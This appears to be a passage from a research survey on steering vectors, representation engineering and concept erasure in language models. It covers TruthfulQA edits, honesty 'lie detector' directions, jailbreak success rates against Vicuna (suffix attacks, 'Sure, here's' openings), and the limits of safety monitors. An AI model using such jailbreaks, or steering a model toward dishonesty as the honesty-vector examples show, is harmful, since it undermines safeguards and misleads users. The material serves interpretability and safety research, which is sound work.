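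Subramani and colleagues trained their vectors using the gradient of a sentence's probability with respect to the vector, which depends on how every later layer processes the edited activations. A difference of means is only the offset between the averages of two groups of activations. It contains no information about the later layers, so the researcher has to test whether shifting activations from one group toward the other changes the text as intended.

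Averaging is therefore close to one step of learning to detect a concept, but not to one step of learning to steer. The objection is stronger against Turner's contrast with Nanda's Othello-GPT edits, which used directions from trained probes. Those directions differ from a difference of means largely in how long the probe was trained.

### Less training, more truth

Li and colleagues tested whether the remaining difference matters. They edited LLaMA-7B's attention heads along four kinds of direction and searched for the best strength α separately for each. One kind was random and served as a control. Another came from contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels. To find it, Li and colleagues sampled one true and one false answer to each question and used the labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

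| Direction added | Best α | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 34.7% | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference of means raised the combined score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the trained probe's weights. In the terms of the derivation, stopping after one step worked much better than training to the end. This suggests that the best detector of a concept may not be the best way to produce it.

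The difference of means also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than four times as much as the probe's weights did, so some of its advantage may come from being a stronger edit. Li and colleagues found that it could be used at greater strengths. The difference may arise partly because they multiply each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Training a probe tends to produce directions along which activations vary little, so the same α can move an activation less far. But a larger α could have made up for that, and they found no strength in their search at which the probe's weights did as well.

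Li and colleagues describe adding the probe's weights as equivalent to gradient descent on the activation. The trained probe stays fixed in that descent, so every step points along its weights. The gradient in the derivation instead changes the probe while the activations stay fixed, and its first step gives the difference of means. The two directions gave different results on TruthfulQA.

The comparison covers one small model and one benchmark, so it doesn't settle which rule is better in general. It does show that using averages instead of trained probes measurably affected the results.

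### Steering vectors as bias terms

The comparison between activations and weights is also exactly right in some cases. Each layer's MLP ends by multiplying its internal activations a by a matrix W and adding a constant vector b, called a bias:

MLP output = W·a + b

The layer then adds this output to the residual stream. Adding c·v to the residual stream after that layer, for every token and every input, therefore produces the same behaviour as changing b to b + c·v and saving the model.

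Li and colleagues released a version of Llama 2 with the truthfulness edit stored in its attention biases, so the edit adds almost no computation when the model runs.

The equivalence requires the same vector at every token, so it holds for some of the five methods and not for others.

| Edit | Can a bias reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | Yes, if the edit also applies to the tokens of the question |
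| Contrastive activation addition | Nearly; a bias would also change the user's prompt, which the original leaves alone |
| Adding the refusal direction | Yes |
| Adding a fixed reading vector | Yes, unless the addition depends on the activation |
| Adding a contrast vector | No, because it changes with the input |
| Activation addition | No, because it changes only a few token positions |

The equivalence therefore fails for activation addition, the method jsteinhardt was commenting on. Later methods used the same vector throughout the text, which made the comparison with weights more accurate.

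Although every constant steering vector is equivalent to a change in a bias, most changes to weights aren't equivalent to any constant steering vector. If fine-tuning changes the matrix W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW·a, which varies with the layer's input a. A steering vector for one layer of GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers, about a millionth of the 1.5 billion parameters that fine-tuning can adjust.

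Turner's team suggested that activation additions might keep a model easier to understand than fine-tuning does, because they leave the weights unchanged. But researchers can store a constant vector in the weights without changing anything the model computes, so unchanged weights can't explain the advantage for such a vector. A more plausible reason is that the edit is small and the researcher knows exactly what it is.

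Some researchers had never treated the boundary between editing activations and editing weights as important. In a later thread about the refusal direction, Dan H, a co-author of the representation engineering paper, said that the paper also edited weights, which was why the team had called their approach representation engineering instead of activation engineering.

### Subtracting one set of weights from another

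Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), is the closest counterpart to activation addition in weight space. One fine-tunes a model on a task, subtracts the original weights θ from the fine-tuned ones, and adds a multiple λ of the difference back to the original:

new weights = θ + λ·(θ after fine-tuning − θ)

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Adding this vector to the original weights with a negative multiplier λ pushes the model away from the task. For example, a researcher could train a model to write toxic text, then subtract the task vector from the original model to make it less toxic. Turner's team noted that this might also be useful for honesty, since training a model to be dishonest and subtracting the change may be easier than training it directly to be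 honest.

Task arithmetic's formula has the same form as activation addition's. Both take a difference, multiply it by a coefficient and add the result. Turner's team itself called the two methods "dual". Anyone who had read about task arithmetic in December 2022 could have thought of subtracting activations instead of weights, and neither operation goes much beyond the smile vector.

Task arithmetic subtracts one set of weights from another, and one of the two comes from fine-tuning, so the method depends on training by gradient descent. Activation addition needs only two prompts, because it subtracts activations that the model already computes when it processes them. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, but Turner and colleagues doubt that editing activations could teach it a new skill.

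Li and colleagues compared the performance of their edit with that of supervised fine-tuning on the same 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, so the results directly compare changing activations with changing weights. The last column is the combined score divided by the truth score.

| LLaMA-7B | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Loss on web text | Informative (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 97% |
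| Fine-tuned | 47.1% | 36.1% | 2.10 | 77% |
| Inference-time intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 2.48 | 89% |

The two methods made the model about equally truthful, but the fine-tuned model avoided answering more often. Fine-tuning preserved the model's ability to predict web text much better, partly because Li and colleagues alternated between training on the questions and training on ordinary web text. They did this after finding that training on the questions alone raised the loss sharply.

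Both methods improved truthfulness, which fits the rule of thumb that ideas that work for activations usually work for weights. But their side effects went in opposite directions, so the results don't support treating the methods as interchangeable. The methods also differ both in what they edit (weights or activations) and in how they compute the edit (training or averaging). Separating these two factors would require training a bias vector by gradient descent and comparing it with an averaged vector in the same place.

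### From pictures to text

The comparison between language and images has the most history behind it, and the difference of means clearly did transfer from pictures to text.

It was unclear in advance whether the technique would work, because GPT-2's training had never required it to handle activations that combined two separate texts. Turner's team said they were surprised it worked at all, let alone so well.

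The method didn't transfer evenly across language models either. The team reported that activation additions worked about as well on Vicuna-13B as on GPT-2-XL, or slightly better, but that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was harder to steer for reasons they didn't understand. A researcher who knew the work on images therefore had good reason to try the method, but not to be confident that it would work.

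### What the missing gradients save

Turner's team emphasised speed as the practical benefit. To make a vector from "Love" and "Hate", they run one forward pass on each word. A training step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much compute as the forward one. Training a vector for 500 steps on a text of similar length would therefore take about as much compute as 1,500 forward passes. The backward pass also needs more memory, because the software must keep intermediate results from the layers it passes through.

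People try more ideas when they can see the effects quickly. Turner's team said that they had spent only a few minutes finding each of the additions they published. After reading that the team had failed to find a vector for French in an hour, one commenter made the smallest GPT-2 produce French-looking text, using a short notebook and no training run. The commenter added up the activations from 56 inputs that began in English and switched to French partway through. The result was not coherent French, which the small model could barely write anyway. Turner's team suspected that so large an edit overwrote most of what the affected activations had contained.

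Averaging avoids training, and this distinguishes it more than its need for little data. Turner and colleagues point out that activation addition needs as few as two samples, while inference-time intervention needs dozens. But gradient descent can also work with little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* studies vectors trained on one example, using the instruction-tuned model Gemma 2 2B in one of its experiments.

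Activation addition still requires a search for good settings. Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient by grid search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. Trying every layer with every whole-number coefficient in those ranges would mean testing 342 combinations. If a researcher judged each one by 100 continuations of 40 tokens, she would run the model nearly 1.4 million times, compared with two runs to make the vector. A coarser grid would need far fewer runs, and Turner and colleagues say good settings are fairly stable in practice, so she may not have to repeat the search for every new vector. Still, in any careful use of the method, most of the computation goes into choosing the settings.

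Li and colleagues also had to search over the number of heads and the strength. They had to train the probes too, but this takes little compute because each probe has only 128 weights. Trained steering vectors also require choosing a layer, but gradient descent can set their length along with their direction. Averaging moves some of the optimisation from the vector to the settings. Picking the best of several hundred settings could also be considered machine optimisation, but Turner's team used the phrase more narrowly, for methods that adjust the vector itself.

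### What an untrained vector can show

The absence of training also matters for what a successful edit says about the model. Write f for the layers before the edit and g for the layers after it, so that the model normally computes g(f(x)) for a prompt x. Activation addition computes

g(f(x) + c·(f("Love") − f("Hate")))

and the text that comes out resembles the usual text but is more loving. For this to happen with many different prompts, the later layers must respond to roughly the same direction in roughly the same way each time. Turner's team took this as evidence that GPT-2 already represents such concepts as directions.

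A trained vector is weaker evidence because gradient descent can adjust all 1,600 of its numbers until the output looks right, and may find a direction that the model never uses when processing ordinary text. A researcher who can only choose among the 342 settings in a grid search is far less able to force a result, particularly if she tests the best setting on new prompts.

Turner's team cautioned that a vector which makes text seem more about weddings to a human reader need not correspond to a single "wedding" feature inside the model. But the maze vectors had already helped them find features inside a network. In the layer where the cheese vector worked best, they found individual channels that tracked the cheese's position. By setting one activation in such a channel to 5.5, they could often send the mouse where they chose.

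## One direction for detection and control

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues based a general method for language models on this connection between editing a network and understanding it, and named the method representation engineering. They look for a direction for each concept, then use it both to measure how strongly the concept is present in a model's activations and to strengthen or weaken the concept. Andy Zou explained in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* that the team uses "engineering" to mean "reading, probing, and control".

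### Asking about a concept

Zou and colleagues compare their approach to brain scans. They use a five-step procedure, which they call linear artificial tomography, to find a direction for a concept such as happiness.

1. Collect texts that vary in the concept, such as short scenarios, some pleasant and some not. The texts don't need labels.
2. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept. The template opens with "Consider the amount of happiness in the following", gives the text, and breaks off after "The amount of happiness is".
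3. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to name an amount.
4. Group the activations into pairs, subtract one from the other, and rescale each difference to length 1.
5. Take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

If the differences are d₁ to d_N and their average is d̄, the first principal component is

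v = the u of length 1 that maximises Σₖ (u·(dₖ − d̄))²

The rule for finding the reading vector was not new. Burns and colleagues had tried it on paired answers in 2022, and other researchers had applied much the same rule to gendered word pairs in 2016.

Honesty is a behaviour rather than an amount the model can be asked to report, so it needs a different prompt template. Zou and colleagues give the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They record the activations at every token of the statement because the model has to follow the instruction throughout.

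When the researchers gave the model bare scenarios, without the template that asks about happiness, the resulting vector was much less accurate at identifying the more pleasant of two scenarios.

The first principal component also depends on how the researcher pairs the texts. In a simplified example, suppose the concept shifts an activation by a vector t of length 2, and the differences between paired activations also vary with the texts' topics, with a variance of 3 along another direction. If every pair contains one text with the concept and one without, in random order, the variance along t is 2² = 4, so the first principal component is the direction of t. If the researcher pairs the texts at random, about half of the pairs contain two texts of the same kind, which don't differ along t. The variance along t then falls to about 2, and the first principal component is the topic direction.

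Zou and colleagues found that random pairs often worked well enough. But they reported that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average, when the texts happened to share a superficial feature that the first component captured.

### Reading truth and lies

One reads a concept from a new activation x by taking the dot product v·x. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to decide which direction along v corresponds to more of the concept, and often to choose the layer.

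Zou and colleagues tested this on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The usual scoring method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. They instead took the answer that a reading vector scored as most truthful. As another comparison, they prompted the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words.

| Llama 2 Chat | Most probable answer | Rating in words | Reading vector |
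|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ranges cover vectors from three different sets of texts, one of which had only five examples, all written by a model. None of the texts came from TruthfulQA's test questions, so the vectors had captured something fairly general. But the 13-billion-parameter model did about as well when the researchers simply asked it to rate the answers.

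For honesty, the team built the vectors from true statements under the two opposite instructions. The vectors distinguished held-out examples of the two kinds with over 90% accuracy. To make a lie detector, the team negated each token's honesty score and summed it over the 20 middle layers to get a dishonesty score.

In one test story, a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and has to say what grade it recorded. The true grade was a D−, and the model first wrote that it would admit this. When the researchers added that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly. The detector also responded when the model only discussed lying, as when it remarked that too high a grade would raise suspicion. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. These directions may therefore track the topic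 of lying or violence as much as the act. The stories are demonstrations and don't measure the detector's error rate.

### Letting the reading decide the edit

The simplest way to control the model is to add or subtract a multiple of the reading vector. In one published example, a model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but subtracting the honesty vector made it say that the highest mountain was in the United States. In another, adding the vector made a model tell the truth after it was told to lie.

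Zou and colleagues also use directional ablation and a conditional edit:

x′ = x + c·sign(v·x)·v

This edit pushes an activation further towards whichever side it is already on. The dot product determines the direction of the edit, so detection and control happen in one step.

"Representation Engineering" tested the conditional edit on Vicuna-13B, using a reading vector computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vector distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's refusals, often made Vicuna comply with harmful requests, but accuracy on instructions that included them stayed above 90% because the model's activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests.

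The next table shows the share of harmful instructions that Vicuna refused and the share of harmless ones that it followed. The test used 500 new instructions, half harmful and half harmless. The suffix attack adds a string of near-nonsense, found by computer search, to the end of an instruction.

| Edit | No jailbreak: refused / followed | "Sure, here's" opening: refused / followed | Suffix attack: refused / followed |
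|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 94% | 65% / 98% | 16% / 98% |
| Add the vector | 99% / 86% | 78% / 95% | 81% / 92% |
| Add it conditionally | 99% / 88% | 84% / 96% | 83% / 92% |

Both edits made the attacks much less effective but also increased refusals of harmless requests. The conditional edit was slightly better, by up to six percentage points, so most of the benefit came from adding the vector rather than from making the edit conditional. Other researchers have since developed conditional steering, and Wehner and colleagues describe a growing group of methods that use a probe, or an activation's similarity to the steering vector, to determine whether to steer and how strongly.

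### Where the 18.1 points came from

The paper's best-known result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA. Zou and colleagues presented the resulting score as the highest at the time. They achieved this gain by editing the model and scoring its most probable answers in the usual way.

A reading vector pushes every activation in the same direction, whatever the input. The team thought this might make its control weak, so they also tried contrast vectors, which are computed separately for each input. They computed these from the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". They edited several layers, starting with the earliest, and recomputed the vector for each layer because every edit changes the activations in later layers. This more than triples the computation needed to run the model.

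To avoid that cost, they trained a permanent version, low-rank representation adaptation, which attaches small matrices to the attention weights. If r is the original model's activation at some layer and r̃ is the adapted model's, the loss for that layer is

‖r̃ − (r + α·contrast vector + β·reading vector)‖

The training texts are general instructions, and training takes only 40 to 80 steps. Merging the matrices into the model's weights afterwards lets the model run as fast as before.

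| Edit to Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Trained low-rank matrices | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The 18.1-point gain, from 35.9% to 54.0%, came from the contrast vector on the larger model. The reading vector gained 6.5 points on that model and 3.1 on the smaller one, not much more than activation addition. The team set β to zero for this test, so the reading vector played no part in the trained matrices.

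A contrast vector is close to activation addition with the user's own text in both prompts, and the team did not use it to detect anything. The two TruthfulQA tests also used different reading vectors, one from a template about the truthfulness of an answer and the other from a template with an instruction to be truthful. The headline result is good evidence that editing activations can raise a TruthfulQA score, but not that one direction can serve for both detection and control.

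### Three tests of the same direction

A less famous part of the paper has a better test of using one direction for both detection and control. The team tried each of five kinds of direction for reading, control and removal in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The data were pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other.

The five candidates were the difference between "Love" and "Hate", the first principal component, the difference between the centres of two clusters found automatically, the difference of means, and the weights of a linear probe. To test reading, the team used each direction to pick the more pleasant scenario. To test control, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier judged whether the continuation with the direction added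 was more positive. To test removal, they ablated the direction and measured how far the reading accuracy fell.

The probe was best at detection, but adding or subtracting its weights hardly changed what the model wrote. "Love" minus "Hate" worked well for detection and control, yet removing that direction made no noticeable difference to accuracy. The principal component and the clusters had a clear effect in all three tests. The difference of means, the older rule behind the smile vector, did best overall in the team's own comparison, ahead of the principal component that they used by default. However, the difference of means needs labels, which the principal component largely avoids.

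*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a companion study, ran similar tests on the 7-billion-parameter model. It came from a 2023 research programme mentored by Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the main paper. The probe picked the more pleasant scenario about 83% of the time, "Love" minus "Hate" about 78%, and random directions about 60%. The direction from a single pair of words was therefore nearly as accurate as a probe trained on thousands of examples. The other directions were all similar to one another, but the probe's had little in common with them. The researchers suspect that the probe relied on chance correlations in the data, which help to classify scenarios but don't affect the later layers.

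In a stricter test, they removed a direction and then trained a new classifier on fresh examples to see whether it could still detect the concept. The new classifier did much worse only when the direction removed was the difference of means or the principal component of paired differences. Removing the principal component of the individual scenarios had little effect, which again suggests that pairing supplies much of the information.

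A good detector can be a poor steering vector because of noise, as the comparison of trained probes with averages showed, or because concepts overlap. Suppose that honesty adds (1,1) to an activation and formality adds (0,1), so that a text with honesty a and formality b gives (a, a + b). The dot product with (1,0) is a, so (1,0) detects honesty perfectly, but adding (1,0) to the activation raises honesty by 1 and lowers formality by 1. Adding (1,1) raises honesty alone, but its dot product with the activation is 2a + b, which also depends on formality. If the two concepts' directions were perpendicular, the same vector would work for both detection and steering. The discussion *The best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* traces a name for this problem, the "predict/control discrepancy", to a 2024 paper by Wattenberg and Viégas.

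### Probes and concept activation vectors

One predecessor of reading vectors is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2016 as a way to find out what each layer of a network represents. With enough labeled examples, few detectors outperform a probe.

In 2017, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which also measure whether the network uses the concept. To find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of stripes and unrelated pictures, and train a linear classifier on the activations that a hidden layer produces for them. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. They then take a picture of a zebra, with activation x, and calculate

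S = ∇h(x)·v

where h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the hidden activation, and ∇h is its gradient. If S is positive, a little more stripiness would raise the score. The final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

This comes very close to steering. For a small number ε,

h(x + εv) ≈ h(x) + εS

so S predicts the effect of adding a tiny multiple of v, without anyone having to make the edit. It gives a precise answer for one prediction on one input. Reading vectors can't do this by themselves, because a researcher has to add them and judge the resulting text. On the other hand, the gradient describes only very small changes, and a large edit may have quite different effects. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that researchers have not used concept activation vectors much on large language models, and that one vector often mixes several concepts.

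| Direction | Labels needed | Detects the concept | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | For every training example | Yes | None from training the probe |
| Smile vector (White) | For every photograph | Yes | Edited images |
| Sentiment neuron | To find the unit | Yes | Edited text |
| Concept activation vector | Examples of the concept | Yes | Calculated effect of a tiny edit |
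| Contrast-consistent search | To choose the sign | Yes | None |
| Reading vector | To choose the sign and often the layer | Yes | Edited text |

Researchers had already used one direction for both detection and control before 2023, as with the smile vector and the sentiment neuron. Zou and colleagues combined this dual use with a way of finding directions that needs few labels, and applied it to honesty, morality, power-seeking and other concepts in chat models. They also routinely checked a direction in several ways, and did not treat its accuracy as proof that it affects the model's behavior.

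### Greenblatt's objection

The paper drew attention outside the field when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about it. In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that Alexander had overstated how much the method added. Greenblatt argued that the natural comparison is with a linear probe, which researchers already knew extremely well. In the paper's comparison of five directions, a probe is at least as good as the new method at detection, and Greenblatt found no case in the paper where probes fail and the new method clearly works.

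Greenblatt also doubted that working without labels makes much practical difference. Somebody has to construct the data so that they vary mainly along the concept of interest. If they vary more along something else, the method finds that instead, as it found the topic in the variance example above once the pairs were random. An instruction to be honest on one side of each pair and dishonest on the other is also, in effect, a label. The criticism applies less well to the scenarios and quiz answers that the team paired at random, although they still had to choose a dataset that varied in happiness or truth.

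Dan H and Zou, who co-wrote the paper, answered that control distinguishes the method from probing. Greenblatt cites Dan H's reply to an earlier objection that the two were similar. Zou, in a comment that another user posted, agreed that probes belong under representation reading, but said that ordinary probes often generalise badly and are "ineffective for (causal) model control". Zou also credited the careful design of the task and the choice of tokens. This fits a comparison on six datasets with the same model, in which reading vectors averaged 82% accuracy and contrast-consistent search 69%, though the two sets of results came from different papers. Principal components and contrast-consistent search had performed almost equally well for Burns and colleagues, so the template probably explains much of the gap.

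Greenblatt grants that a probe trained in the standard way probably works less well for control, and that the new method may need less data. Greenblatt counts three main contributions: a clear framework for using simple classifiers to look for dangerous behaviour, a single method for detection and editing in which each can help check the other, and more cases where labels aren't required. But Greenblatt expects a direction's usefulness for control to make it at best a moderately better detector.

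Reading and control may involve different properties. Greenblatt guesses that a reading vector for lying detects whether the text contains lying anywhere, and that adding the vector makes the model continue as though the text already contained lies, much as it would after a prompt full of them. A safety monitor needs to detect that the model is about to lie, which is different from both. The detector also reacts to text that merely talks about lying, which fits Greenblatt's guess.

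The user who posted Zou's comment raised a further problem. If all that matters is detection, a probe does better on familiar data. If an effect on the model makes a detector more trustworthy, the difference of means beats the principal component. And the difference of means is itself a kind of probe, one trained with a heavy penalty on large weights. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ, training stops where λθ equals the gradient. A large λ keeps the weights near zero, where the gradient for two groups of equal size is a quarter of the difference of means, so

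θ ≈ (mean(with) − mean(without)) / 4λ

The authors' reply is therefore right about probes trained in the usual way, but a small change to the training produces a probe that is good for control.

### What later tests and surveys kept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, testing directions for 500 concepts in two sizes of the chat model Gemma 2, with 144 training examples for each concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance to the user's request.

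| Direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Trained for both at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The probe was a far better detector than the reading vector, which supports Greenblatt's view of reading. The reading vector steered slightly better than the probe, as Zou would expect, but the difference of means did better than the reading vector at both detection and steering. However, the test put Zou's method at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues left out much of what Zou credits for its success. They paired the activations at random and describe no template asking about the concept.

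The last row covers a single direction that Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent to detect a concept and steer towards it. It detected concepts about as well as the best alternatives and steered more than twice as well as the difference-of-means direction. One direction can apparently do both, but finding the best one may take training.

Other comparisons of ways to calculate a direction gave similar results. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that made such comparisons, and the difference of means did best in six. Principal components tended to do worse. Their main example from the 2023 paper was the trained low-rank matrices.

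Both 2025 surveys nevertheless use the paper's name for the whole field, including methods that came before it. Wehner and colleagues prefer it to "activation steering" because it also covers edits to weights, which is the reason Dan H had given. They define the field by control, and note that researchers don't usually design probes to control anything. Bartoszcze and colleagues stay closer to the original paper and treat reading and control as two halves of the subject. They call linear artificial tomography "foundational", but add that in practice researchers use either principal components or an ordinary linear probe for its last step.

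## Removing a direction: from gender in word embeddings to refusal in chat models

Zou and colleagues removed directions mainly to check that they mattered. Other researchers had been removing directions since 2015, at first to make word embeddings less sexist. The best-known use is Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work on refusal.

The operation is directional ablation, known in linear algebra as a projection. For a direction r of length 1,

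x′ = x − (x·r)r

After the subtraction, x′·r = x·r − (x·r)(r·r) = 0, so removing r again would change nothing. x′ is also the closest vector to x that has no component along r.

This guarantee covers only the direction r. Any later computation that uses activations only through their dot product with r now gets zero for every input. The concept is gone only if the network represented it along r alone, and much of the work on removal aims to handle cases where the network also represents it in other ways.

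### Gender in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" also turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker". To find a gender direction, they computed the differences within ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and took the first principal component, which explained most of the variance.

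They projected this direction only out of words that aren't gender-specific, since "grandmother" should keep its gender. To find the gender-specific words, they listed 218 by hand and used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the embedding. They then made every neutral word equally distant from both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that "babysit" is no longer closer to one of them.

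Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. The workers found 19% of them stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. They credit Ben Schmidt with independently proposing, in 2015, a simpler version that removed one dimension for each gendered pair.

In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that such methods mostly covered up the bias. The rest of the embedding still contained enough information to recover a word's original gender association.

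### One classifier after another

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded by repeating the projection with directions learned from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property from the vectors.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing.

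A linear classifier could at first tell the embeddings of male-associated words from those of female-associated words with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. Gender was evidently present in many directions that the hand-picked pairs missed.

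The method is guaranteed only to prevent linear classifiers from recovering gender. A small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy, and a profession's nearest neighbours were still mostly words that had originally shared its gender bias.

The toy example of friendly and neutral texts shows why removing one classifier's direction is not enough. The friendly texts were at (3,1) and (5,3), the neutral ones at (0,1) and (2,3), and the widest-margin classifier pointed along (1,−1). Projecting that direction out moves the friendly texts to (2,2) and (4,4) and the neutral ones to (0.5,0.5) and (2.5,2.5). The friendly texts still have higher coordinates on average, so a second classifier can do better than chance. Projecting out the difference of means, (3,0), instead leaves both groups at (0,1) and (0,3), where no classifier can tell them apart.

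*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this replacement, taking the difference between the two groups' means as the direction and projecting it out once. In the gender experiments, one projection achieved what the iterative method needed 10 to 15 projections to do. A non-linear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy.

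Iterative projection had also made word vectors agree better with human judgements of similarity. This improvement probably came from deleting dimensions in general rather than from removing gender, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by removing their single gender direction and then several random ones.

Both the rule and the operation that Arditi and colleagues used on refusal were therefore in print, together, by December 2022.

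### What equal means guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) supplied the theory by proving that a linear probe can learn nothing about a property from a set of vectors if and only if the groups defined by that property all have the same mean vector. Here, "learn nothing" means that no linear probe achieves a lower loss than the best probe that ignores its input, for the kinds of loss normally used in training.

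Projecting out d, the difference between the two means, meets this condition. The means differ by d before the edit, and projection removes all of d, so they are equal afterwards.

Two groups can have equal means and still differ. Suppose one group's vectors have the values −1 and 1 on some axis, and the other's have −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, so a trained linear probe gives the axis no weight, but a rule based on distance from zero separates them perfectly. A neural network can recover gender in this way after a successful linear removal.

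Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − [q·(x − μ) / (q·d)] d, with q = Σ⁻¹d

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The edit moves x along the difference of means, as before, but it uses a different direction, q, to decide how far. For two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, q is the direction of a fully trained linear probe. LEACE thus measures the concept with the better detector and removes it along the line between the averages.

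In an earlier example, the group means differed by (2,2), and the variance was 1 on the first axis and 4 on the second. For a vector that lies (0,4) from the overall average, ordinary projection subtracts (2,2). LEACE subtracts only (0.8,0.8), because a large value on the noisier second axis is only weak evidence of which group the vector belongs to.

LEACE also leaves the average activation unchanged. Plain directional ablation sets the component along r to zero for every input. Zero can be far from that component's usual value if the activations share a large offset along r.

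The guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit, and only for that data as a whole. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from numerical summaries of chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis tend to occur together. After the removal, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also prove that when two properties are correlated, no edit can remove one of them linearly both overall and within each group while keeping any linear information about the other. The same kind of correlation had mixed gender into White's smile vector.

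### Removal as a test of what a model uses

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. It used iterative nullspace projection to remove the information from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and checked whether BERT got worse at that task.

Any large edit may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the results below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

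| Property removed from the last layer | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (commonest label) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
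| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the row for the start of a phrase, a probe could read the property fairly well, but removing it did no harm, so the last layer contained information that BERT did not rely on. Removing part of speech did far more damage than the random control. In a version of the test with hidden words, the removal led BERT to replace "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the property.

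The row for grammatical relations shows the method's weakness. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, as the random control confirms.

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When they removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, later probes came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. Later layers can therefore rebuild much of what an edit removes, presumably from non-linear traces or neighbouring words, so keeping a concept removed requires editing more than one layer.

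### Projection while GPT-2 writes

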